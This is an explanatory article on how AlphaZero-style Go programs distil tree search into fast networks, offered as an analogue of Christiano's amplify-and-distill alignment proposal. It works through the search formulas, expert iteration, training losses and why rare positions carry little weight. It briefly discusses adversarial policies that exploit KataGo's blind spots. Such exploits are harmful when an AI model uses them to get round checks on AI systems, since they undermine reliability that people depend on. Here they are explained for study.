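# Distilling tree search into fast networks in AlphaZero-style programs, as an analogue of amplify-and-distill

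## Go, tree search and the amplify-and-distill proposal

In machine learning, distillation means training a fast system to reproduce the decisions of a slower one. Programs modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which play Go, chess and shogi, depend on it. They choose each move by a slow search through possible continuations, then train a neural network to predict the moves the search selects, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has proposed training aligned AI with a similar loop in which slow deliberation replaces the search. Both methods raise the question of what is lost when a fast network is trained to imitate a slow, careful process, and whether anyone would notice.

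Go is a good place to look for an answer, mostly because so much of it is easy to check. The rules determine who won, and anyone with a public Go program can compare its fast network with its slow search on the same position. Go also presents a puzzle, since the opponents that Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* beat a superhuman program in more than 97% of games but lose to human amateurs.

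### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Black goes first. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured and removed, as *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) briefly explains. The empty points directly next to a stone along the grid lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. A player captures an opponent's chain by filling its last liberty, and the whole chain then comes off the board. Players also use the looser word *group* for stones that belong together, whether or not they all touch.

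A player may not make a move that leaves the new stone without liberties, unless the move captures enemy stones and so opens one. This exception determines whether a group is alive, meaning that it can never be captured. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. If White surrounds a black group whose only eye is a single point, White can fill every outside liberty and then play inside the eye. That move is legal because it takes Black's last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two separate single-point eyes, it is alive, because a white stone in either eye would capture nothing while the other eye remained a liberty, so both moves are illegal.

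A group without two eyes may still survive by connecting to a living group, or by capturing some of the surrounding stones before it is captured. Working out whether it will survive can require following a long sequence of moves and replies. When a group of thirty stones dies, its owner loses thirty points and the opponent gains about as many, so misjudging one group can lose a game that was otherwise won.

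A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. White also receives a few points, called komi, to offset Black's advantage of moving first.

At the end of a game, human players agree on which of the remaining stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture if play went on, and remove them before counting. Programs need a rule that doesn't depend on such an agreement. Most use Tromp-Taylor scoring, which treats every stone left on the board as alive and gives an empty region to a player only if that region touches no enemy stones. KataGo, the program that Wang and colleagues attacked, uses a variant that first removes enemy stones from areas that an algorithm can prove safe. In other areas, a single dead enemy stone still stops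 a player from scoring the empty region it touches. As Wang and colleagues point out, a program that passes too early can therefore lose a position that human players would have scored as a win.

Handicap stones are free moves that the weaker player gets at the start of a Go game. They make games between unequal players more even and give a rough measure of the difference in strength. The first version of DeepMind's AlphaGo gave four stones to Crazy Stone, then among the strongest commercial Go programs, and still won 77% of the games.

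### Networks, search and ratings

A player with unlimited time could solve Go by following every line of play to its end. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. That gives about $10^{360}$ lines of play, which is too many to search. Their program, AlphaGo, used two separate networks to reduce the search. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few candidates. A *value network* estimates who will win from a position, so the search can stop there without playing the game out. AlphaGo's successors combine the two into one network, which takes in the board and returns 362 move probabilities (one for each of the 361 points and one for passing) and a single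 number for the prospects of the player to move. A move's *prior* is the probability the policy network gives it before any search.

*Tree search*, short for Monte Carlo tree search, grows a tree of possible futures one position at a time. Each pass down the tree is a *visit*; many papers use "simulation" or "playout" to mean much the same thing. A pass starts from the current position and steps from move to move, favouring moves that have done well so far, have a high prior, or have had few visits (the next section gives the formula). When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds that position, runs the network on it once, and uses the resulting value estimate to update the average for every move along the path. The program repeats this until it has used its allotted visits. The share of visits that went to each move available in the current position forms the *search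 policy*, and in serious play the program picks the move with the most visits.

Visits per move measure how much a program searches. AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, trained with 1,600 visits per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo with as many as ten million. A program can also skip the search and play straight from the policy network, which is called *no-search play* and shows how strong the fast network is on its own. The gap in strength between play with and without search is the most direct measure of what distillation has not transferred to the network.

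A good network makes the search stronger and lets it consider fewer moves. According to DeepMind (2018), a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per chess decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the conventional engine it beat tens of millions.

The training data come from *self-play*, in which the program plays both sides of a game and searches before every move. Training then pushes the policy network towards the search policy and the value network towards the actual winner, using a formula given in a later section. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as becoming its own teacher. It starts with random moves and uses no human games. Its first run produced 4.9 million games in about three days. The program trains only on positions that its own games reach, and there may be large regions of Go that those games almost never reach.

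To compare players, researchers use *Elo ratings*, which fit one number to each player so that differences between the numbers predict results. The chance that player $a$ beats player $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

where $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the two ratings. A 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 76% chance of winning, and a 400-point gap about 91%. The formula can do well even between very strong programs. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, an earlier version, at 4,858. That gap predicts 87 wins in 100. In a 100-game match with far more thinking time, AlphaGo Zero won 89.

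Elo has limits, though. A rating depends on the pool of opponents used to calculate it. The same team included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals because ratings based only on games among the programs were unrealistically high. Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so that anyone who beats a champion must be at least close to championship level, but the opponents that Wang and colleagues trained badly violate this assumption.

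### From AlphaGo to KataGo

AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions recorded on an online Go server. It then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself without search, and games of this kind also supplied the training data for the value network. AlphaGo added tree search after training, to choose moves in real games. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Experts had expected such a result to be at least ten years away, according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2020).

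The original AlphaGo used search only to choose its moves, not to train its networks. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was the first published version of AlphaGo to use search in training and the first to learn without human games. It also dropped rollouts, the quick games that AlphaGo had played to the end with a crude policy to get a second estimate of who was winning. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

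Two earlier versions of AlphaGo had already learned from games played with tree search, but DeepMind described them only in the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to Silver and colleagues, the version that played Lee Sedol trained its value network on fast games played by the whole program, not by the policy network alone. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, used the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games.

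AlphaZero extended the method beyond Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi and Go, with nearly identical settings. In matches of 100 games, it lost none to the chess engine Stockfish and eight to the shogi engine Elmo, and it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40. Programs that train their networks on the results of their own search are now called AlphaZero-style.

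DeepMind did not release its programs, so outside researchers mostly work with open reimplementations of the method. Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Leela Zero is a community effort whose contributors donate time on their own graphics processors (GPUs) (*Mobile Networks for Computer Go*, 2020). KataGo matters most for what follows. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, its creator, Wu (2020), set out to reduce the computation needed for training. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, while ELF OpenGo had needed about 74.

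KataGo kept training long after that first run, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues chose it as their target. It is also unusually easy to inspect, because the project releases the networks from its entire training history. A researcher can take any of them, set the number of visits, and see how it plays.

### Amplify and distill

Christiano (2017) connected AlphaGo Zero to his own work the month it appeared. In the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he called the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

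The strategy starts with a fast but weak system. Suppose it answers questions about as well as a sensible person would without time to think. A single call gives a mediocre answer to a hard question, but many calls together can give a better one. One call breaks the question into pieces, others answer the pieces, and another combines the results. This arrangement, often with a person directing the calls, is the amplified overseer. It makes better decisions than the weak system but is far too slow to use every time, so the next step is to train a fast system to predict what the overseer would decide. That system replaces the weak one, a new overseer makes many calls to it, and the process repeats.

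In AlphaZero, the weak system is a neural network that outputs a policy and a value. Tree search amplifies the network by calling it hundreds of times to choose one move. Training the network's policy output to predict the search policy then distills the search into the network.

Amplify-and-distill is attractive for alignment because people might have good reason to trust the overseer, which works in small steps that each look reasonable, and might hope that the copy inherits the properties that earned that trust. Whether amplification itself keeps a system trustworthy is disputed, and a later section covers that question. But even a perfect overseer helps only if the distillation is *faithful*, meaning that the copy matches the overseer wherever people will use it, including on rare inputs. Ordinary testing is poor at establishing this, because a copy that agrees with its overseer on 999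 questions in 1,000 will pass almost any random check, and the check will reveal very little about the remaining question. Elo ratings have the same weakness because they average over the games that opponents normally play. Wang and colleagues distinguish average-case from worst-case performance, and they attacked KataGo to find out whether a program far above human level on average would also be safe in the worst case.

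## How tree search improves on the network's own choice of move

Tree search plays better than the network that guides it because it applies the network to many positions. Without search, the program chooses a move using only the network's output for the current position. A search of 1,600 visits runs the same network on up to 1,600 positions that could follow, including those after the opponent's best replies, and the results can lead the program to choose a different move from the one the network initially ranked highest. The search's only sources of Go knowledge are the network and the rules of the game.

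### One visit, step by step

For every position $s$ in the tree and every legal move $a$ from it, the program stores three numbers: the move's prior $P(s,a)$, its visit count so far $N(s,a)$, and $Q(s,a)$, the average of the value estimates from those visits. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. In Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero, a move with no visits yet has a $Q$ of 0.

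A visit starts at the current position, the root of the tree. At each position it reaches, the program selects the move

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \,\right]$$

which means the move with the largest total in the brackets. The sum $\sum_b N(s,b)$ runs over all legal moves $b$ and gives the number of visits that have gone through any move from $s$. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores. The term after $Q$ is the move's bonus. Each visit to a move shrinks that move's bonus and slightly raises the bonus of every other move. As visits accumulate, the bonuses of well-explored moves fade and their averages count for more.

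Selection ends at a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds the position and runs the network on it once to get an estimate of its value and the priors for the moves available there. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the actual result instead of an estimate.

Finally, the program backs the value up along the path to the root, adding one to $N$ and updating the average $Q$ for each move. Because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other, the program flips the value's sign at each step, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes for Leela Chess Zero, an open AlphaZero-style chess program. Each $Q$ therefore measures how good a move is for the player who makes it. When the opponent is to move, the program can use the same rule to pick the replies that are best for the opponent.

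When the visits run out, the program turns the counts at the root into the search policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits. As $\tau$ falls towards 0, the probability concentrates on the most-visited move. AlphaGo Zero used $\tau = 1$ for the first 30 moves of each training game to make the games varied, then played the most-visited move for the rest of the game.

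The program chooses the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value, because an average based on one or two visits can easily be a fluke. A move collects many visits only if its average stays high as the search keeps returning to it.

### A search that overturns the first choice

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the policy network gives A a prior of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Without search, the program would most likely play A. But the opponent has a strong reply to A. The value network's estimate for the position right after A does not account for this reply, and is 0.2 for the program. After the reply, the estimate drops to −0.6. Every visit through B returns 0.3, and every visit through C returns −0.3, though in a real search the values would vary from visit to visit. The table shows a search of 20 visits with $c = 1$, omitting only visits to B.

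| Visit | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Move selected | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (highest prior) | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | 0.3 |
| 11 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.32 | A | −0.6 |
| 17 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.40 | C | −0.3 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | −0.08 | B | 0.3 |

On visit 2, A's total is its average of 0.2 plus a bonus of $0.6 \times \sqrt{1}/2 = 0.3$. The search goes one step further than on the first visit and finds the opponent's reply, which lowers A's average to −0.2. B then has the highest total and gets the next eight visits. Meanwhile, A's bonus grows until the search tries A again on visit 11, with the same bad result. C gets its only visit on visit 17.

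The final counts are 3, 16 and 1. With $\tau = 1$, the search policy is 0.15 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.05 for C, compared with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search used the same network that produced the priors. It improved on the network's first choice by searching one move past the position after A, which the network had evaluated wrongly, to a position that the network evaluated correctly.

### Why this counts as policy improvement

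In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from the results of their own actions, a policy is any rule that gives each move a probability in each position. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give the standard definition of a policy improvement operator. It takes a policy $\pi$ and returns a policy $\pi'$ for which

$$V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{in every position } s,$$

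with a strict improvement in at least one position unless $\pi$ was already optimal. Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average result of following $\pi$ from $s$ onwards. One way to meet this definition is to shift probability, in each position, towards moves with higher values. If the three-move example's values of −0.6, 0.3 and −0.3 are correct, a player who draws moves at random from the priors averages −0.30, and one who draws them from the search policy averages about 0.14.

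Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo Zero's tree search a powerful policy improvement operator because its probabilities "usually select much stronger moves" than the network's own. They pair it with policy evaluation, which means estimating how good a policy is. AlphaGo Zero does this by playing games with search and recording who wins. Training the network on the search probabilities and the winners, which the next section covers, completes one round of the loop.

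Tree search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, though this is an observation about how well the program plays and not a theorem. The evidence for it is good. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) tested MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of its games instead of receiving the rules. They ran a single network with different amounts of search, down to none. In the Atari game Ms. Pacman, play with search stayed ahead of play without it throughout training. Longer searches helped far more in Go than in Ms. Pacman.

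A mathematical account of what the search computes came later. In *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), Grill and colleagues showed that the visit counts approximate the solution to a problem that researchers already knew from other kinds of reinforcement learning. The problem is to find the policy $y$ that gets the most value while paying a penalty for straying from the current policy:

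$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y} \left[\, \sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(s,a)\log\frac{P(s,a)}{y(a)} \,\right], \qquad \lambda_N = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

$N$ is now the total number of visits from the position and $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it becomes very large if $y$ gives almost no probability to a move with a substantial prior. This penalty is the "regularisation" in the paper's title. The solution has a simple form,

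$$\bar{\pi}(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(s,a)}{\alpha - Q(s,a)},$$

where $\alpha$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Grill and colleagues rewrote the search's selection rule and proved that it always selects the move whose extra visit would increase the bracketed quantity fastest. Each visit therefore nudges the visit shares towards $\bar{\pi}$. If $\bar{\pi}$ stayed fixed and every move were counted as having one extra visit, each move's share would end up within $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$ of its value in $\bar{\pi}$. In the three-move example, the exact solution after 20 visits is about 0.17, 0.81 and 0.03, close to the actual shares of 0.15, 0.80 and 0.05.

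The search policy is a compromise between the priors and the values the search has gathered. The weight on the priors, $\lambda_N$, shrinks with the number of visits $N$, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. In the example it is 0.19 after 20 visits and would be 0.02 after 2,000. A long search can therefore override a strong initial preference that a short search often can't.

### When there are too few visits

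A search with few visits can fail to improve on the network at all. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that such searches mostly repeat the network's initial preferences, so they produce many training positions with little new information about which moves to prefer. Grill and colleagues identify three reasons why visit counts work poorly when visits are few. When a search finds a good move late, the counts take many more visits to reflect it. Counts are also coarse, since five visits can only express probabilities in steps of 0.2. And the search cannot raise the probability of a move it never visits, however good that move is.

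To test this, they modified MuZero to use the exact solution $\bar{\pi}$ in place of visit counts. On Ms. Pacman, which has at most 18 actions, the modified program did much better than the original with 5 visits per move. With about 24 visits or more, the two versions performed similarly.

The search can even make play worse. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so sampling a move from the network yields an average value of 0.2. A search that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one always misses the winning move, so its average is 0. Without added noise, AlphaZero's selection rule has the same problem. It visits the first two moves, returns to the first, and reaches the winning move only on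 its fourth visit.

During training, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this still does not guarantee an improvement, because the noise can spoil a policy that was already optimal.

Their fix, Gumbel AlphaZero, changes how the search picks moves at the root. The network gives each move a score called a *logit*, essentially the logarithm of the move's probability. The program adds a separate random number to each logit, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The move with the highest total is then an ordinary random draw from the network's policy, and the moves with the $n$ highest totals form a random sample of $n$ different moves.

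With $n$ visits, the program examines each of those $n$ moves once. It then adds to each total a score that rises with the value it found, and plays the move with the highest result. The random numbers stay the same throughout, and the proof rests on that. One of the sampled moves is the one that a random draw from the network would have produced. The program abandons it only if another move overtakes it after the value scores come in, which can happen only if the other move has a higher value. For any set of random numbers, then, the final move is at least as good as the network's own draw, so it is at least as good on average:

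$$\mathbb{E}\left[q(A_{\text{final}})\right] \ge \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a)$$

where $q(a)$ is the true value of move $a$ and $\pi(a)$ its probability under the network. In the example with values 0, 0 and 1, a sample of two moves contains the winning move about 49% of the time. If the value scores carry enough weight, the program's average rises from 0.2 to 0.49.

With more visits available, the program also has to decide how to divide them among moves. It might sample 16 moves, spread 200 visits over four rounds, and discard the worse half of the remaining moves after each round. Danihelka and colleagues tested the method in MuZero on a 9-by-9 Go board. Ordinary MuZero failed to learn when trained with 16 or fewer visits per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 visits, the Gumbel version did at least as well as ordinary MuZero.

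The failure at low visit counts therefore came from the rules for allocating and counting visits, and better rules can fix it. But the guarantee assumes that the search finds the correct value of every move it examines. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, likewise state that ordinary AlphaZero's search improves the policy as long as its value estimates, which come from the value network, are accurate enough.

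### Errors the search inherits from its networks

The search depends on the same networks it is supposed to improve on, using their priors to choose which moves to explore and their value estimates to evaluate the resulting positions. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, ran into this dependence when they tried to compare new search methods. A mediocre method can look strong if its priors and values are accurate, and a better one can fail if its value estimates are poor, so they had to compare each method with a standard search that used the same priors and values.

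Consider first what a low prior does. Suppose that the program's favourite move averages 0.5 and takes nearly all the visits. Another move is in fact much better, but the policy network has given it a prior of 0.001. It has no visits, so its $Q$ is 0 and it starts with a deficit of 0.5. With $c = 1$, the search will first try it when its bonus makes up the difference:

$$0.001 \times \sqrt{N} \approx 0.5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N \approx 500^2 = 250{,}000$$

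The favourite also has a small bonus, which pushes the exact figure slightly higher. In general, the search first tries a move with prior $P$ and deficit $\Delta$ after about $(\Delta / cP)^2$ visits, so a prior ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many visits. At a prior of 0.01 the search tries the move after 2,500 visits, and at 0.0001 after 25 million. With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 visits, a move at this deficit needs a prior of at least 0.0125 to be tried at all. Most of the 250 or so legal moves in a typical position must have lower priors than that.

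A single visit may not be enough to bring the move back into consideration. If the value network rates the resulting position at 0.5 or more, the search will soon return to the move. But if the estimate is 0, the visit halves the move's bonus without raising its average, and the search won't try the move again until it has made about a million visits.

These figures depend on the settings. In practice, $c$ often grows during a search. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses

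$$c = \log\frac{N + 19{,}652 + 1}{19{,}652} + 2.5,$$

which brings the wait in the example down to about 25,000 visits. That is a tenth of the original figure but still more than 15 times AlphaGo Zero's budget. The starting value of 0 makes a difference too. If a player is losing and every move tried so far has a negative average, an untried move looks better than all of them, and the search gets to it early. So the neglect is worst for moves of the player who appears to be winning, such as a quiet defensive move that the position urgently needs.

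The same arithmetic applies at each position in the tree, where $N$ counts only the visits that pass through that position. If 1% of visits reach a position, it takes 100 times as many visits from the root before the search tries a neglected move there. The training noise does little to help. AlphaGo Zero weighted the noise at 25% and the network's priors at 75%, but only at the root, and in any one search most of the noise falls on about ten moves.

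Older game programs guarded against this kind of oversight with their standard method, minimax, which tried every move at each step because a move that seems harmless can begin a deep attack. Plaat recounts that Monte Carlo tree search shocked researchers who had grown up with minimax, because it skips moves by design and yet played Go much better. The drawback is that the search relies on the policy network to identify which moves are safe to skip.

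Value errors can mislead the search even when every prior is reasonable. Suppose that move A leads to the loss of a large group twenty moves later, but the value network rates every position before the capture at 0.8 for the program. A's average will then be high, so the search will send most of its visits there. Searching the opponent's replies doesn't help much, because the same network rates the positions leading up to the capture as bad for the opponent. More visits return the same 0.8 until some of them get past the capture to positions that the network rates correctly.

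How long this takes depends on how widely the visits spread. The search reaches the end of a twenty-move line after about 70 visits if the critical move gets nine tenths of the visits at every step, but needs about two million if that move gets only half. Even then, the early mistaken values remain in the average. If A's first 1,000 visits returned 0.8, it would take another 385 returning −1 to pull its average below an alternative worth 0.3.

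AlphaGo Zero's training may contain a mild example of a wrong value estimate that was slow to correct. A ladder is a forced chase in Go that can run across the entire board, and human beginners learn about it early. Silver and colleagues were surprised that the program learned ladders only much later in its training, after it had discovered many more sophisticated ideas. They did not establish why, but wrong value estimates are slow to correct when the result of a long forced line becomes clear only at the end.

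Oren and colleagues derive a rule that makes the search give less weight to more uncertain value estimates. It improved overall results in experiments that included Gumbel AlphaZero on chess and 9-by-9 Go. Their derivation assumes that errors are random, average out to zero and are independent from one move to the next. That may be a fair description of most errors in most positions, but it is a poor description of a *blind spot*, a class of positions that a program misjudges although it plays well elsewhere. There, the estimates along a whole line can be wrong in the same direction, so averaging more of them does not help. Even with ten million visits per move, KataGo lost 72% of its games against the strongest opponent that Wang and colleagues trained, in positions that a later section examines.

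The score of a finished game is the only input to the search that the networks cannot distort, because the program computes it from the rules. Near the end of a game, many visits reach a finished position, so the search can correct even serious network errors. In the middle of a Go game, with perhaps a hundred moves still to play, almost no visits get that far. The priors and value estimates also influence which endings the search reaches.

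The self-play games used in training also supply real results, except for those that ended in resignation. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigned games that its search rated as clearly lost, so the recorded winner of those games depended on the program's own estimates. To check for mistakes, Silver and colleagues had the program play 10% of the games to the end, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games the program could have won. But the program also played both sides of those games, so the check could miss a win that neither side could find.

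## How the search's choices are trained into the network

A search produces a better choice of move for one position. Unless the network learns from that choice, the program must do just as much search the next time a similar position comes up. How much the network learns depends on the target, which is what it learns to predict, and on the training positions.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed the same loop as AlphaGo Zero independently and named it *expert iteration*. A slow *expert* chooses moves by tree search, and a fast *apprentice*, usually a neural network, learns to imitate it. The loop starts from any initial policy and an expert that uses this policy to guide its search. Each round then has four steps:

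1. The apprentice plays against itself, and the program collects positions from the games.
2. The expert searches each position and records a target, such as the move it chose or its full search policy.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the targets.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes the expert stronger.

Ordinary imitation learning ends at step 3, so the expert's strength limits what the apprentice can gain. Step 4 raises that limit in every round. According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice guiding it, and on how close the next apprentice comes to the expert. In amplify-and-distill terms, the first is the gain from amplification and the second reflects the loss from distillation. A round makes progress only if the gain exceeds the loss.

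### Learning Hex from a search

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on the board game Hex, using a 9-by-9 board. Players take turns placing stones on hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White by connecting the left and right edges.

Their first expert was a plain tree search with no network, which made 10,000 visits per move and evaluated positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. It searched 100,000 positions, and they used the results to train two networks. One learned to predict only the expert's chosen move $a^*$, and the other learned to match the full search policy. If $p(a)$ is the probability the network gives move $a$, and $N(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$ out of $N$, the quantities to minimise are

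$$L_{\text{chosen}} = -\log p(a^*), \qquad L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_a \frac{N(a)}{N}\,\log p(a).$$

The network trained on the search's chosen moves and the network trained on the full search policy predicted the expert's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. But the network trained on the full policy was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games between them.

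The two networks make different mistakes. Suppose two moves are equally good, and the search gives one 5,050 visits and the other 4,950. The chosen-move target treats the second as wrong, so the network is trained to learn a distinction that hardly affects the game. The full target treats them as nearly equal and penalises the network heavily only for preferring a move that the search rejected. It also ranks the moves that the search did not choose, which is useful because the network's probabilities for all the moves will guide the next search.

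After training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, this time from its own games, the network gained another 120 Elo points. Playing without search, it won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-visit search it had learned to imitate. A plausible reason is that random playouts make any single search noisy, and a network trained on 400,000 searches averages out some of the noise.

The network then guided the search, which won 97% of games against the plain version despite running at half the speed. Doubling the plain search's visits instead would have given it a win rate of only 56%.

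Anthony and colleagues next compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a policy gradient method. REINFORCE plays games with the network alone, then makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Both methods started from the same network. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced networks that played better without search, and they improved steadily in all five runs. Anthony and colleagues attribute this steady improvement to the search, which considers several replies to each move, so its plans are not tailored to one opponent.

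A longer run added a value network and about 7.4 million more searched positions. Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training, so the fast network had become stronger than the slow systems it was trained to imitate. The final program, searching with 10,000 visits, won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 at the same number of visits and 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad in Hex since 2009. Anthony and colleagues could not obtain the stronger MoHex 2.0, which they put about 250 Elo points above MoHex 1.0 on an 11-by-11 board.

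### The AlphaGo Zero loss

For each training position, AlphaGo Zero calculates a number called the loss, which measures how far off the network's predictions of the search policy and the winner are, and it adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average. As Plaat sets it out, the loss is

$$l = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the value error, where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win the game and −1 if that player lost, and $v$ is the network's estimate of $z$. The average squared error is smallest when $v$ equals the average result, so if players win 60% of games from similar positions, the best $v$ is 0.2. Even then the average squared error is 0.96, because each game ends in either 1 or −1.

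The second term is the cross-entropy between the search policy $\pi$ and the network's policy $p$, the same quantity as $L_{\text{full}}$ above. The third is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights $\theta$, multiplied by a small constant $c$, which is unrelated to the exploration constant in the search. This penalty discourages large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training data. Wu set $c$ to 0.00003 for KataGo and replaced the squared value error with a cross-entropy on wins and losses.

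Suppose a search of a position with three legal moves produces the policy (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the network's output is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.5 + 0.2\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.2) \approx 0.485 + 0.241 + 0.161 = 0.887.$$

Even if the network matched the target exactly, the result would be 0.802, because the search divided its visits among several moves. Only the remaining 0.085 measures the network's error, and it equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section.

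The gradient of the loss with respect to each move's logit is the network's probability minus the target's, which is −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 in this example. Training therefore raises the first logit and lowers the other two, and the gradient on the first is twice as large as on either of the others. The gradient on a logit is never larger than 1 in size, however badly the network misjudges the position.

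### How little a rare position counts

Training minimises the average loss over the positions in the data. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, write this average out for the policy term:

$$L = -\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log p(a \mid s),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of training positions that are position $s$. If self-play never reaches a position, its weight is zero.

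Consider a position, or a class of similar positions, that makes up one millionth of the data. Only one move saves a large group. The search finds it and gives it essentially all the visits, but the policy network gives it a probability of 0.001. The cross-entropy is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, all of it error, which is about 80 times the error in the worked example. Its contribution to the average loss is

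$$10^{-6} \times 6.9 = 0.0000069.$$

If the network's error on every other position is 0.085, as in the example, this catastrophic mistake raises the average error by less than 0.01%. Reducing the error on the other positions by 0.01% would lower the loss more than fixing the mistake completely.

The training steps have the same imbalance. The mistake produces a gradient of magnitude about 1 on the vital move's logit, five times the largest in the worked example, but it is very rare. KataGo trains on batches of 256 positions, so about one batch in 3,900 would contain a position with this mistake. The 241 million positions from its main training run would include about 241 of them.

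That may be enough if the rare positions resemble common ones, since the network can apply what it learned from those. It is much less likely if the right move depends on a pattern found almost nowhere else, or if similar-looking common positions require a different move. The calculation also assumes that the search gets the position right. If the search makes the same mistake as the network, the target matches the prediction and the policy term measures almost no error.

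### Which positions the network learns from

A learner trained only on an expert's games makes small mistakes that lead to positions the expert would never have reached. It has no examples to follow there, so it makes further mistakes. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by letting the learner play. The expert supplies the right move for each position the learner reaches, and the program adds these examples to the data and trains again. Anthony and colleagues used DAgger for their three extra batches of Hex positions. They note that expert iteration, when it keeps all its old data, is the same as DAgger except that it also improves the expert.

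AlphaGo Zero also learns from positions that the program reaches itself, but it plays its training games with search. These positions suit a program that will also search in real games. They suit play without search less well, because the network alone makes mistakes that search would have avoided, and so reaches different positions. They also leave out most of the positions that the search evaluates with the network, because only positions that occur in a game become training examples.

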